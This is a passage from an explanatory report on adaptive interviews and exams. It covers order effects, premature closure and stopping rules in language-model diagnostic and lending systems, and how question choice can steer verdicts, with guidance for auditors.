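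In the usual exam model, a strong examinee's slip counts for far more than a weak examinee's lucky guess, because the model assumes that even the weakest examinee sometimes guesses right but a very strong one almost never slips. Take a sharply discriminating question of average difficulty (*a* = 2, difficulty 0) with a 20 percent chance of a lucky guess. An examinee of ability −3 answers correctly 20 percent of the time and an average one 60 percent, so a right answer is only 3 times as likely from the average examinee. An examinee of ability 3 answers wrongly about 0.2 percent of the time and an average one 40 percent, so a wrong answer is about 200 times as likely from the average examinee. After one slip, a strong examinee needs many right answers to make up the loss. The Rasch model allows for neither accident, so a slip and a lucky guess of the same size count equally.

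The four-parameter model adds a ceiling, *d*, to the guessing floor, *c*:

$$P(\text{right answer})=c+(d-c)\,\frac{e^{a(\theta-b)}}{1+e^{a(\theta-b)}}$$

With *d* at 0.98, even the strongest examinee gets 2 percent of questions wrong. The slip in the example then counts against the examinee by a factor of about 19 instead of 200. When Rulison and Loken combined this model with a prior that assumes less about the examinee, estimates of able students' ability recovered faster after a poor start and ended closer to the truth. The model also did slightly better than another remedy, saving the most discriminating questions for later.

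The selection rule also makes it harder to recover from early failures. Chang and Ying (2008), in *To Weight or Not to Weight?*, tried to explain why some examinees scored much lower on adaptive exams than they would have on paper. They showed mathematically that after a few early failures, a rule that maximises information tends to pick easy, highly discriminating questions. A right answer to such a question shows that the examinee is above its level, but hardly shows how far above. If nobody guesses, an examinee of ability 2 is 8 percent more likely than one of ability 1 to answer a question of difficulty −1 correctly when the question's discrimination, *a*, is 1, but less than 2 percent more likely when *a* is 2. An able examinee can get a run of these questions right and still score too low, unless the exam is long or continues until the estimate is precise enough. Chang and Ying concluded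 that the scoring should give the first questions less weight.

Some researchers doubt that the problem is large. *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* (Jian, Dai and Deng, 2021) reviews the dispute. Barton and Lord, who introduced the ceiling in 1981, rescored thousands of students on four exams with it set at 0.99 and 0.98 and found changes too small to matter in practice. Green argued in 2011 that very able examinees rarely miss questions of middling difficulty, and that the supposed bias comes from selective analysis. A researcher who looks only at able students who started badly has picked out the unlucky ones. These are good reasons not to expect a large effect on average scores, but they matter less to a candidate who misread the first two questions and whose result depends on how quickly the exam can correct for them.

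The remedy can also backfire by lowering a student's score. Jian and colleagues compare scoring methods on a fixed test of ten questions. A hypothetical student who missed the third-easiest question but got four other easy ones right scored −0.76 under a model with no allowance for guesses or slips. With a 20 percent allowance for guessing and a 5 percent allowance for slips on every question, the same student scored −1.82. An exam board that adds an allowance for slips should therefore check which scores fall as well as which rise.

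In *A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses*, Gao, Zhao and Wang (2026) also weight answers unequally, but they give more weight to answers on questions close to the examinee's ability. They report better estimates both for examinees who slip or guess and for those who answer normally. The gain is greatest early in the exam, before the questions have settled at the examinee's level.

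Exam boards could let candidates correct their slips, but many adaptive exams forbid this because testers commonly believe that changing answers makes the exam less efficient and biases its scores. Some testing programmes gave up adaptive exams over the issue, according to *Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision* (2015), which proposes a design that permits changes. *The Effect of Review on Student Ability and Test Efficiency*, by Lunz, Bergstrom and Wright, describes an experiment in which 220 students could review and change their answers at the end of an adaptive exam. Their ability estimates before and after the review had a correlation of 0.98. Review therefore changed the ranking very little, although the results of a few students near the pass mark may still have changed. Review at the end of the exam also comes too late to change which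 questions were asked.

### Language models that judge as the evidence arrives

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested order directly in *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*. They split 1,050 published medical cases into single observations, about 26 per case, and gave them to a language model one at a time. After each observation, the model either waited or chose one of ten diagnoses, and its choice was final. Three other models had marked the earliest point in each case at which the evidence ruled out the nine wrong diagnoses. The researchers shuffled only the observations before that point, in up to four ways per case, and changed nothing else. Because the model couldn't request information, the test separates how it judges evidence from how it chooses questions.

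Across nine models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families, shuffling changed between 29 and 53 percent of outcomes. An outcome counted as changed if the model gave a different diagnosis, or gave a diagnosis in only one of the two orders. Much of this probably came from early stopping, as in the loan example. For eight of the models, outcomes differed in only 6 to 21 percent of comparisons when the model waited for sufficient evidence in both orders. (The ninth answered so early that only seven cases qualified.) These comparisons exclude cases in which a model answered too early, so the gap between the two ranges isn't an exact measure of the effect of early stopping.

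When the evidence became sufficient, a model gave the ten diagnoses almost the same probabilities in both orders, yet it might answer in one order and wait in the other. An auditor who compares only the model's stated or measured confidence would miss this difference, so the test has to record verdicts.

These percentages are raw rates of disagreement, so they include any changes that would have occurred without shuffling. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues either repeated an observation the model already had or added an irrelevant remark, such as one about sunny weather. Neither added medical information, but the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5 to 34.4 percent of comparisons.

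The kind of evidence that comes first also matters. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,035 cases presented in instalments. Laboratory results prompted models to answer at once, and holding those results back until later avoided a drop in accuracy of up to 23.3 percent. The stronger models regained most of the lost accuracy when they were allowed to revise their answers. On 600 cases from medical licensing questions, GPT-5-mini was right 76.5 percent of the time in its first answers and 94.8 percent in its final answers, after all the evidence, compared with 95.5 percent when it saw the whole case at once. A system that can't revise its first verdict loses that improvement. Models don't always correct their errors, though. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), 65.6 percent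 of 323 wrong or partly right first diagnoses were still not right by the third round.

### One patient, two openings

When the model also chooses the questions, a first impression can influence what evidence it collects. Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMB*, measured this with a benchmark in which a language model acts as the doctor and interviews a simulated patient. (Kesmen also led the work on MoBayes.) Each patient has one to four conditions, and the model must name all of them after at most 20 questions. None of the six models named the exact set in more than 10 percent of interviews. The records did contain the necessary information. On one of the benchmark's two sources of cases, a simple statistical program that read the whole record recovered 79 to 99 percent of the sets, depending on the number of conditions.

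To test the effect of the opening, the researchers created 195 simulated patients, each with two equally severe conditions, and had each model interview every patient twice. One interview opened with the main complaint and two further findings from the first condition, and the other opened with the equivalent findings from the second. The patient's record was identical both times. GPT-5.6 found the condition whose findings opened the interview 65 percent of the time and the other condition 32 percent. For Gemma-4, a smaller open model, the figures were 58 and 41 percent. Most often, in 47 percent of interviews, GPT-5.6's verdict included the opening condition but not the other. It included both in only 17 percent.

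So for many patients, the diagnosis depended on which of their symptoms they happened to mention first. A borrower with both a missed payment and a new job might likewise mention either one first.

A follow-up experiment with GPT-5.6 changed only two findings in the opening of each interview. It used 97 patients drawn from 21 pairs of diseases. One version followed the first complaint with two symptoms of only the first disease in the pair, and the other followed it with two symptoms that both diseases cause. With the shared symptoms, the model named the second disease in 51 percent of interviews, up from 37 percent, and named the first about as often. The model apparently considered the second disease more readily when it could explain symptoms already reported. It named both diseases in 32 percent of interviews, up only from 27 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

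These openings were more one-sided than most real ones, since they gave three findings for a single condition. Kesmen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ordinary interviews that began with one complaint, using four open models and 54 cases with a second condition as severe as the first. After every question, a fresh copy of the model read the transcript and listed the diagnoses it supported. The opening condition led by 8 percentage points at the start and by 16 at the end, although the second figure is uncertain (the 95 percent interval runs from 2 to 29). Because the fresh copy never saw the interviewing model's suspected diagnoses, the growing lead suggests that the questions themselves led to more evidence for the opening condition.

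### A decision tree that asked better questions

To find out how much the questions mattered, Kesmen and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 with a decision tree, a conventional program that always asks the question with the highest expected information gain. Both chose from the same 49 questions and could ask up to 20. Each patient had one or two of seven respiratory diseases, and a program looked up the answers in their records. GPT-5.6 asked the maximum of 20 questions in 334 of 336 interviews. The tree needed an average of 10 for patients with one disease and 7.5 for patients with two.

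The tree's questions each yielded 0.42 bits of information for patients with one disease and 0.53 bits for patients with two. Over the same number of questions, GPT-5.6's yielded 0.27 and 0.26 bits each. The researchers then swapped the evidence so that a different judge could read each collection of answers. The table gives the percentage of patients whose exact set of diseases the judge named.

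| Questions chosen by | Judge | One disease | Two diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6 | 35.7 | 17.3 |
| Tree | Tree | 92.9 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.6 | Statistical program | 73.8 | 45.8 |
| Tree | Statistical program | 89.3 | 73.2 |
| Tree | GPT-5.6 | 47.0 | 23.2 |
| None (full record) | GPT-5.6 | 42.3 | 26.2 |

With the statistical program as judge, the tree's shorter interviews beat GPT-5.6's longer ones by 15 points for one disease and 27 for two, a difference that comes from the questions. But GPT-5.6 also judged poorly when it had the tree's answers or even the full record, often because it named too many diseases, so better questions alone would not have fixed its verdicts. The tree and the statistical program had learned from thousands of patients made by the same generator as the test patients, an advantage they would lack in a clinic.

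The tree also adapted its questions more than GPT-5.6 did. Each patient with two diseases had a counterpart with the same opening but only one of the diseases. Over the first five questions, GPT-5.6's choices for the two patients overlapped more than the tree's did (0.73 against 0.66, where 1 means identical). The second disease changed some of the answers, but GPT-5.6 still asked mostly the same questions.

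One possible explanation is that the model assumes only one diagnosis can be true. The probabilities of all the diagnoses must then add up to 100 percent, so a second condition can become more likely only if the first becomes less likely. Once one diagnosis is almost certain, no further question scores highly, and the system is unlikely to look for a second condition. A designer can avoid this by giving each condition a separate probability of being present. The experiments with shared symptoms don't show whether GPT-5.6 works this way.

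Asking more questions didn't help either. When the researchers made GPT-5.6 continue to 20 questions after it was ready to stop, most of the diagnoses it added were wrong. A longer interview would help in the loan example, where the missing answers would have cancelled the early ones, but it does little for a system that keeps asking about its first idea.

The two-opening test covered only GPT-5.6 and Gemma-4. The other four models in the main benchmark were the Flash versions of Gemini 3.8, Qwen3.8, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1, and all six ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Newer models, or the same ones with more reasoning, may do better or worse, so a buyer should run the test on the exact model and settings the product uses.

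### How to run an order test

An order test measures how often the verdict changes when the same person goes through the system several times. A language model's verdict can change even when nothing else does, so each run needs a comparison that differs from it in only one respect.

| Run | What stays the same | What changes | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The transcript and its order | Nothing | |
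| Reorder | The questions and answers | Their order | Repeat |
| Restart | The person and the opening | The system asks its questions afresh | Repeat |
| Change the opening | The person | Which true fact comes first | Restart |

The repeat and reorder runs test only the judge. The auditor gives it a finished transcript, asks for a verdict, and then does the same with the answers shuffled. This is worth doing twice, once with the stopping rule off, so that the judge sees every answer, and once with it on. If the verdict changes only when the rule is on, the system is stopping too soon. If it also changes with the rule off, the judge is giving too much weight to answers in some positions. A program that multiplies likelihood ratios will reach the same verdict in any order when the rule is off, apart from rounding errors.

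An auditor can't shuffle a transcript freely if one answer refers to another. "Yes, but only since March" makes no sense before the question it answers, so the auditor should move each question together with its answer and keep follow-ups after the question that prompted them.

Restarting the interview tests the system's choice of questions. *MTDiag* (2026) describes two interviews that begin with the same sentence from a patient who has had a headache for about three weeks. One examiner asks about a tender scalp, pain when chewing and changes in vision, and correctly diagnoses giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. The other keeps asking about migraine. If restarts give different verdicts much more often than repeats do, the outcome depends on which questions the system happened to pick.

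To test the effect of a changed opening, the auditor chooses two true facts from the person's record, one that favours acceptance and one that counts against it, and starts an interview from each. The record must stay the same. In an early version of the experiment with shared symptoms, Kesmen and colleagues deleted a finding from the record, but the simulated patient kept reporting it. They then left the records alone and varied only the opening.

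The answers should come from a fixed record, and preferably a program should look them up. A language model playing the respondent may answer differently when the order of the questions changes. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), question order shifted the results of four models that answered a housing survey but had no statistically detectable effect on human respondents. An auditor who uses such a model could attribute a change to the interviewer when it came from the respondent.

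An adaptive exam also needs a test of how well it recovers from early mistakes. The auditor takes simulated examinees well above the pass mark, changes their first two right answers to wrong ones, and lets the exam continue normally. The auditor then compares the share who fail with the share who fail without the change.

The auditor should compare verdicts in pairs and use the same number of runs for every condition. Suppose each run has a 5 percent chance of departing from a person's usual verdict. Then 64 percent of people will have at least one unusual verdict in 20 runs, so a system tested 20 times with shuffled answers and only twice without shuffling would look sensitive to order even if it were not. Each person should also count equally, however many shuffles they had, which is why Feng and colleagues averaged within each case before averaging across cases.

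*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar check on the order of answer options rather than questions. It used 33 runs per item, 21 in the original order and 12 with the options reversed. Models favoured the option listed first by only 2.1 percentage points on average, and all 33 answers agreed in 82.7 percent of item-model combinations. However, GPT-5-mini showed an order effect of 23.3 points in a different part of the study, which used yes-or-no questions. An average over several models or formats can therefore hide a serious fault in the one a buyer plans to use.

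Suppose an auditor runs 200 borrowers through a lender's system. Restarting changes the verdict for 8 percent of them, and changing the opening changes it for 20 percent. The opening accounts for about 12 percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 7 points. With only 50 borrowers, the margin would be about 13 points, and the auditor couldn't rule out chance. Many of the test cases should be close to the decision threshold, because a borrower with overwhelming evidence on one side will get the same verdict with almost any order of questions. The auditor should report borderline and clear cases separately, since a set full of borderline cases would exaggerate how often the order affects ordinary applicants.

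The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. If the system accepts 60 percent of borrowers when the good news comes first and 45 percent when the bad news comes first, applicants can gain by learning what to mention first. If it accepts 52 percent either way but not the same people, neither order is better overall, and verdicts near the threshold depend partly on chance. In both cases, the 8 percent of verdicts that changed on a plain restart are also a fault, even though the opening didn't cause those changes.

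Fixed records can't show whether a person would have answered differently after other questions. To test this, a lender or employer can randomly assign real applicants to one of two question orders and compare the two groups' answers and acceptance rates. Each applicant goes through only one order, so the test measures only the average effect and can't identify whose verdict would have changed.

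## Deciding when enough has been asked

The lender's system that stopped at 90 percent certainty could accept or reject the same borrower, depending on which answers came first. A designer has to decide how much evidence the system needs before it judges someone, and what happens to people when it never collects that much.

### Rules that count or calculate

The simplest rule is fixed length, where the system asks everyone the same number of questions and then decides. A lucky start can't end the interview early, but clear cases take as long as close ones. The designer can shorten the clear ones without changing any verdict. For example, if the majority of 11 equally weighted answers decides the case, the system can stop once one side has six, because the remaining answers can't reverse the result.

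An exam that reports a score can instead stop when the standard error of the ability estimate falls below a set value. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, so a Rasch exam that needs 16 well-matched questions to reach 0.5 needs 64 to reach 0.25. This rule suits a pass-or-fail exam less well, because a candidate far above the pass mark needs a much less precise estimate than one close to it.

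In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test for choosing between two hypotheses. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of the answers and stops when the product reaches an upper or a lower limit:

$$\text{upper limit}=\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}\qquad\text{lower limit}=\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

For a lender, α is the share of bad borrowers it is willing to accept by mistake, and β is the share of good borrowers it is willing to refuse. If both are 5 percent, the system accepts when the product reaches 19 and refuses when it falls to 1/19. If all answers are equally informative and one of the two hypotheses is exactly right, no other rule with the same error rates needs fewer questions on average.

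NCSBN's *2026 NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026) sets out the rules for ending the US nursing licence exam. After at least 85 questions, the computer stops once it is 95 percent certain whether the candidate is above or below the passing standard. If it reaches 150 questions without that certainty, it passes anyone whose final ability estimate is at or above the standard. If time runs out, it applies the same comparison to candidates who have answered at least 85 questions and fails those who have answered fewer.

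A verdict at 150 questions can therefore be much less certain than 95 percent. If all 150 were well-matched Rasch questions, the standard error would be about 0.16. A candidate whose estimated ability was 0.05 above the standard would pass, with only about a 62 percent chance that their true ability was above it. An exam has to set a cutoff somewhere, and candidates who fail can try again after 45 days. A buyer of a system with a similar fallback should ask how many verdicts come from it and whether refused applicants get another chance.

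Like the usual selection rules, a single confidence threshold ignores how much harm a mistake would do. A triage system that stops at 95 percent certainty could send home a patient with a 2 percent chance of a heart attack without asking anything, because it is already 98 percent certain that the patient isn't having one. Suppose that missing a heart attack does 100 units of harm, calling an unnecessary ambulance does 1 and asking a question does 0.05. Sending the patient home then does 2 units of harm on average, and calling an ambulance does 0.98. Suppose also that 90 percent of heart attack patients and 20 percent of the others would answer yes to a particular question. Asking it, and calling an ambulance only if the answer is yes, reduces the average harm to about 0.45 units, including the harm of asking, so the system should ask it.

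*Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that tries to minimise the expected harm from a wrong diagnosis plus the total cost of the questions. When it stops asking, it gives a leading diagnosis and a set of plausible alternatives, so a doctor can see what it has not ruled out.

### A lead of three answers

All the rules that calculate certainty need accurate figures for how informative each answer is. Suppose good borrowers give a favourable answer to each of a lender's questions 75 percent of the time, and bad borrowers 25 percent of the time. Each favourable answer then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and each unfavourable one a ratio of 1/3. With Wald's limits of 19 and 1/19, the system stops when favourable answers outnumber unfavourable ones by three, or the reverse, because 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 is the first product above 19. If good and bad borrowers are equally likely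 at the start, the system reports 27/28, or 96.4 percent, certainty and is wrong 3.6 percent of the time.

The answers may be less informative for some borrowers, such as those answering in a second language or those without the regular salary that the questions assume. Suppose the good borrowers in this group give favourable answers 60 percent of the time and the bad ones 40 percent, a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. A lead of three then gives a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5³ = 3.375, and the error rate is 1/(1 + 3.375), or about 23 percent. The system still assigns each answer a likelihood ratio of 3, so it reports the same certainty as before.

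| | Ratio really 3 | Ratio really 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty the system reports | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Wrong verdicts | 3.6% | 22.9% |
| Average number of questions | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Answers that go against the verdict | 23% | 32% |
| Interviews undecided after 10 questions | 10% | 27% |

A fixed form has the same problem, but its records can reveal it. With a ratio of 3, a majority vote over 11 answers is wrong about as often as the three-answer lead (3.4 percent of the time). With a ratio of 1.5, it is wrong about 25 percent of the time. In the second group, where the ratio is 1.5, 37 percent of interviews would end six to five, and the system would report only 75 percent certainty for each of them. If the ratio were 3, as the system assumes, 11 percent would end that way. Under the three-answer rule, every completed interview ends with the same lead and the same reported certainty.

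An auditor can still find signs of the fault in the interview logs without waiting to see who repays. If interviews with one group run longer, or contain more answers that go against the verdict, than the system's model predicts, that group's answers are probably less informative than the system assumes.

Longer interviews could bring the error rate in the second group back below 4 percent, but the system would need a lead of eight answers, which takes 37 questions on average. The lender would do better to write questions that suit these borrowers or to pass their cases to a person.

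### When a language model decides that it is ready

In many language-model interviewers, the developer tells the model to ask questions until it has enough information, and the model decides when that is without an explicit calculation. The main risk is premature closure, in which the model settles on a judgment before it has asked enough.

OncoRounds, the benchmark in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, from the first clinic visit to planning long-term treatment. At each turn, a model could request one piece of information or commit to a diagnosis and treatment plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1 percent across diagnosis, alternative diagnoses and treatment.

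The models requested about 57 percent of the available data in each of the first two rounds but only 26 percent in the third, when the genetic results that guide treatment became available. Several asked for one or two items before answering. Models that obtained more of the data generally scored higher (a correlation of 0.69). But a stronger model may be better at both asking and diagnosing, so the correlation doesn't prove that asking more would have helped the models that asked for less.

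Of the first diagnoses that were wrong, 65.6 percent were still not right in the third round. Of the 307 that were right, 49.2 percent were still right by then. The researchers write that incorrect diagnoses persisted at "nearly twice" the rate of correct ones, but 65.6 percent is about a third higher than 49.2 percent.

The comparison is also hard to interpret because the later rounds required more specific answers. A model that correctly named acute myeloid leukaemia in the third round got only partial credit if it left out the subtype and risk category. Many of the "lost" diagnoses got partial credit for this reason, and the share of completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17.0 to 11.6 percent between the first and third rounds. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its faulty first diagnoses, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

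Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to check whether it asked enough questions. One study scored the written reasoning of 17 models on a scale designed for clinicians, and 91 percent of the samples reached the level for high-quality reasoning, but a careful argument from incomplete evidence can still be wrong. An auditor learns more by listing what the model could have requested and comparing that list with what it did request.

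Telling models to wait has limited effect. Fang and colleagues told models to answer only when they had sufficient information, yet more than 55 percent of answers came within the first two instalments of a case. Med42-70B, a medical model, answered 99.9 percent of cases after seeing only the question and the answer options, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 3.7 percent. When the researchers held back the diagnostic question until the models had seen all the evidence, accuracy was on average about 20 percentage points higher than that of the models' first answers. A designer can apply the same idea by having one component conduct the interview and another give a verdict only after the interview ends.

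### Answering too soon or not at all

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) define premature closure more broadly, as any answer or advice given when the model should have asked for more information, declined to answer, or referred the patient to a doctor. In one test, they removed the correct option from medical exam questions and allowed five models to decline to answer. The models still chose a wrong option about 70 percent of the time. A prompt that stressed safety reduced this to about 48 percent.

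The models couldn't ask for anything in these exam questions, so the results show a readiness to answer rather than poor interviewing. A test with open-ended health questions is closer to a real conversation. The models answered prematurely 73 to 96 percent of the time when doctors had judged that more context was needed but saw no obvious danger, compared with 5 to 36 percent for urgent questions with missing context. The models seem to respond more to signs of danger than to missing information. Loan and job interviews rarely contain such signs, so a model may be just as ready to answer early there, although Handler and colleagues tested only medicine.

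Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, measured when models give a diagnosis. Their benchmark, Safe-Psych, contains 1,048 case notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital, each divided into up to five sections, such as symptoms, history and examination. Two psychiatrists marked the earliest section at which the notes supported a diagnosis. A model received the sections in order, getting the next one each time it asked for more information, and the case ended when it gave a diagnosis.

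Without instructions to hold back, the models made most of their diagnoses too early, and these early diagnoses were less accurate than those made at the right point. At the first section, GPT-5.4 asked for more information in only about a quarter of the cases that needed it. When told to ask or abstain if the evidence was insufficient, the models diagnosed too early much less often, but they often failed to give any diagnosis.

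Individual models showed the same trade-off when they were given the complete notes and allowed to abstain. Gemma-3-27B gave a diagnosis in over 90 percent of the cases where psychiatrists considered the information insufficient. Mistral-3.1-24B did so less often, but it also abstained in nearly 60 percent of the cases that contained enough information. The 90 percent figure is less reliable because few cases had insufficient information.

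The size of the trade-off depends on the model. Handler and colleagues found that their safety prompt cut Grok 3's wrong choices on one set of exam questions from 75 to 29 percent, but also made it less accurate on questions that did have a right answer. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on such questions. A buyer who asks for a more cautious prompt should therefore measure how often the model in use gives a verdict too early and how often it leaves a case undecided despite sufficient evidence.

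### What more questions cost

Extra questions help only if the system asks useful ones and uses the answers well. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in simulated consultations of up to 20 turns and found that accuracy usually levelled off after 6 to 12. The most accurate model, Kimi-K2.5, was right 42 percent of the time after collecting only 14 percent of the facts in the patient's record, while HuatuoGPT collected 37 percent and was right 36 percent of the time. Kesmen and colleagues likewise found that forcing extra questions added mostly wrong diagnoses.

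Other evidence favours asking more. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues, 2026), a neurosurgeon played the patient and scored 18 models, which could ask up to 20 questions per case. In non-emergency cases, models that asked more questions generally took better medical histories (a correlation of 0.65). Qwen3-Max was an exception, using all 20 questions but scoring only 61 percent for history-taking. The nine newer models, tested in June 2026, averaged 69.5 percent overall, compared with 48.7 percent for the nine tested in October 2025.

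A model's own confidence can be a workable signal to stop asking questions. *MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) tested one version of a diagnostic system that stopped when it reported 95 percent confidence, after 16.3 turns on average. It was right in 51.7 percent of cases, compared with 51.6 percent when it had to use all 20 turns, so the skipped questions would not have helped. The result doesn't show that diagnoses given with 95 percent confidence are right 95 percent of the time, so a buyer has to check that separately.

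The signal also became less reliable when the researchers added other components. In one version, ten simulated doctors read the same conversation and suggested diagnoses. Their agreement raised the system's confidence even though their opinions were not independent evidence, so the system stopped asking questions too soon and became slightly less accurate.

Each additional question also takes time and gives people another chance to leave. If 2 percent of the remaining respondents leave at each question, 18 percent will have left after 10 questions and 33 percent after 20. The lower completion rate of Symptomate's longer chat version may be partly due to this. Accuracy figures based on completed interviews leave out everyone who gave up, so a buyer should ask for the completion rate at each possible length.

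Asking more questions also reduces privacy. An answer about health or family stays in the file even if it had no effect on the verdict. A system that calculates its verdict can check whether any combination of remaining answers could change the outcome, and stop if none could. If the judge is a language model, an auditor can delete individual answers from finished transcripts and run the judge several times on each version. Questions whose answers almost never affect the verdict are candidates for removal.

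### Setting a minimum and a route to a person

As well as setting a minimum number of questions, the designer should list the topics that could reverse a verdict, starting with those from past cases in which staff overturned a decision. Otherwise, a system can meet the minimum by asking about only one topic. NCSBN, for example, sets a share for each subject in the nursing exam. Medication and infusions make up 13 to 19 percent, or 11 to 16 questions in the shortest exam. A topic should count as covered only when the respondent has given a usable answer, so "I don't understand the question" does not cover it.

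To choose the minimum number of questions, the designer can run several hundred test interviews with the stopping rule off and have a separate copy of the judge give a provisional verdict after each question. If 12 percent of verdicts change after the sixth question but only 2 percent after the tenth, ten is a reasonable starting point. Stable verdicts can still be wrong, so the designer also needs to check them against known outcomes or expert opinions. Presacan and colleagues had two psychiatrists independently mark the earliest point in each transcript at which they could decide. In cases where both psychiatrists found the information sufficient, they agreed on that point 94 percent of the time. A lender could have two experienced loan officers mark its transcripts in the same way.

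The minimum works best if the system covers the main topics before it concentrates on its leading hypotheses. Sanghvi and colleagues tested when their system should start asking questions to distinguish between its candidate diagnoses. Its accuracy was 34.7 percent when it started at the second turn and 52.8 percent when it waited until the tenth.

Emergencies need an exception. In one case that Masuda and colleagues used, a man had just had a stroke, and the right decision was to cut the questions short and start treatment. A triage system should therefore be able to call for urgent help at any time but need full coverage before it tells someone to stay at home. Designers should disclose when the coverage required differs between verdicts, since a rule that lets a lender refuse early but accept only after full coverage would favour refusal.

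Every interview should also end with an open question, such as whether the respondent wants to add anything that could affect the decision. This would have given the borrower with a signed contract a chance to mention it. The system must be able to ask more questions if the reply raises something new.

Finally, the designer has to set a maximum number of questions and decide what happens when the system reaches it. MoBayes, from Kesmen and colleagues, asks a minimum number of questions, then stops as soon as one diagnosis passes a set probability, and abstains if none has done so by the maximum. The system in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) asks at most five questions and stops earlier if no remaining question would help. A system can run out of useful questions while still uncertain, so the record should state why each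 interview ended.

A person should take over when the system abstains, when a required topic remains open, when answers contradict each other or when the respondent asks for a person. With the three-answer rule and a maximum of ten questions, 10 percent of borrowers would go to a reviewer if their answers were as informative as the system assumed. In the group whose answers are less informative, 27 percent would, so a rising referral rate is another warning that the questions don't suit the people answering them. Even with the maximum, about 23 percent of the verdicts the system still gives in that group would be wrong, so reviewers should also check a random sample of confident verdicts. They need the time and authority to contact respondents and ask new questions, because the missing fact may be one the system never asked about.

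## Detecting questions that push towards a conclusion

A system can cover every required topic and ask the minimum number of questions, but still favour refusal by the way it asks them. This is hard to detect because each question may look reasonable on its own and every answer may be true.

### Routes and causes

A system's questions can favour a verdict in four ways. The first is the choice of topic. A lender's system that asks about missed payments but never about savings will collect mostly bad news. The second is wording. "Why did you fall behind on your rent?" presupposes that the borrower fell behind, unlike "How have your rent payments gone?" The third is follow-up. If the system asks three more questions about a missed payment but none about a pay rise, the record will contain much more detail about the bad news. The fourth is when the system stops asking. A system that refuses a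 borrower after two bad answers but needs five good ones to accept can refuse someone because of a short run of bad luck.

An auditor has to check each route, because a system can word every question neutrally and still ask only about a borrower's weak points.

The right fix also depends on what causes the steering. The operator may want it, as when a broker earns a commission on every approved loan. Training can also produce it unintentionally. If developers reward a system for matching the decisions of past loan officers, it may learn to ask the questions those officers used to justify refusals. The steering may also come from an early guess, as when GPT-5.6 tended to find whichever condition the patient mentioned first.

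When a system steers its questions towards its own guess about the respondent, the verdict it favours changes with the guess. Steering that comes from the operator or from training usually favours the same verdict for every respondent. To separate the operator's influence from that of training, an auditor can remove the operator's instructions and repeat the interviews. Any steering that remains comes from the model, the question pool or the selection rule.

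### An honest investigation that convicts more people

The choice of questions can change many verdicts even when the judge makes no mistakes. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts when guilt is at least 50 percent likely. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask expert witnesses, but must report the full results. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict 30 percent if the investigation settled every case.

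The prosecutor gets more convictions with a less precise investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that half of these 60 are guilty, which just meets the threshold for conviction, and convicts them all. The court therefore convicts twice as many people as are guilty, even though the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

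The judge assigns a 50 percent chance of guilt to 60 defendants and zero to the other 40, so the average belief in guilt is still 30 percent. No honest investigation can change that average if the judge interprets it correctly, because each belief then equals the share of guilty defendants among those with the same result. Averaging these shares, weighted by group size, gives the share of guilty defendants overall. But the verdict depends only on whether the judge's belief reaches 50 percent, so the prosecutor gains by bringing as many defendants as possible to exactly 50 percent.

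Convicting these 60 people produces 30 wrong verdicts, the same number as acquitting everyone would have, so this investigation has not made the judge's verdicts more accurate.

An adaptive system can achieve the same result with unbiased questions, just by choosing when to stop. Suppose each answer moves the judge's belief a little, and the system stops only when the belief reaches 50 percent or falls to nearly zero. If a share *s* of interviews reach 50 percent, the average final belief is 0.5*s*. This must equal the starting belief of 0.3, so *s* is 60 percent. Real systems have a limited pool of questions and usually can't continue for so long, so the effect should be smaller.

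Two common checks would miss this kind of steering. Checking the accuracy of the judge's probabilities would find no problem, since half of the defendants given a 50 percent probability of guilt are guilty. The conviction rate is also a poor guide to how many defendants are guilty. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a court with the same kind of judge that convicts 40 percent of defendants. If zealous prosecutors designed every investigation, only half of those convicted were guilty, or 20 percent of all defendants. At the other extreme, everyone convicted and up to half of those acquitted were guilty, or up to 70 percent of all defendants. A lender's refusal rate is just as hard to interpret.

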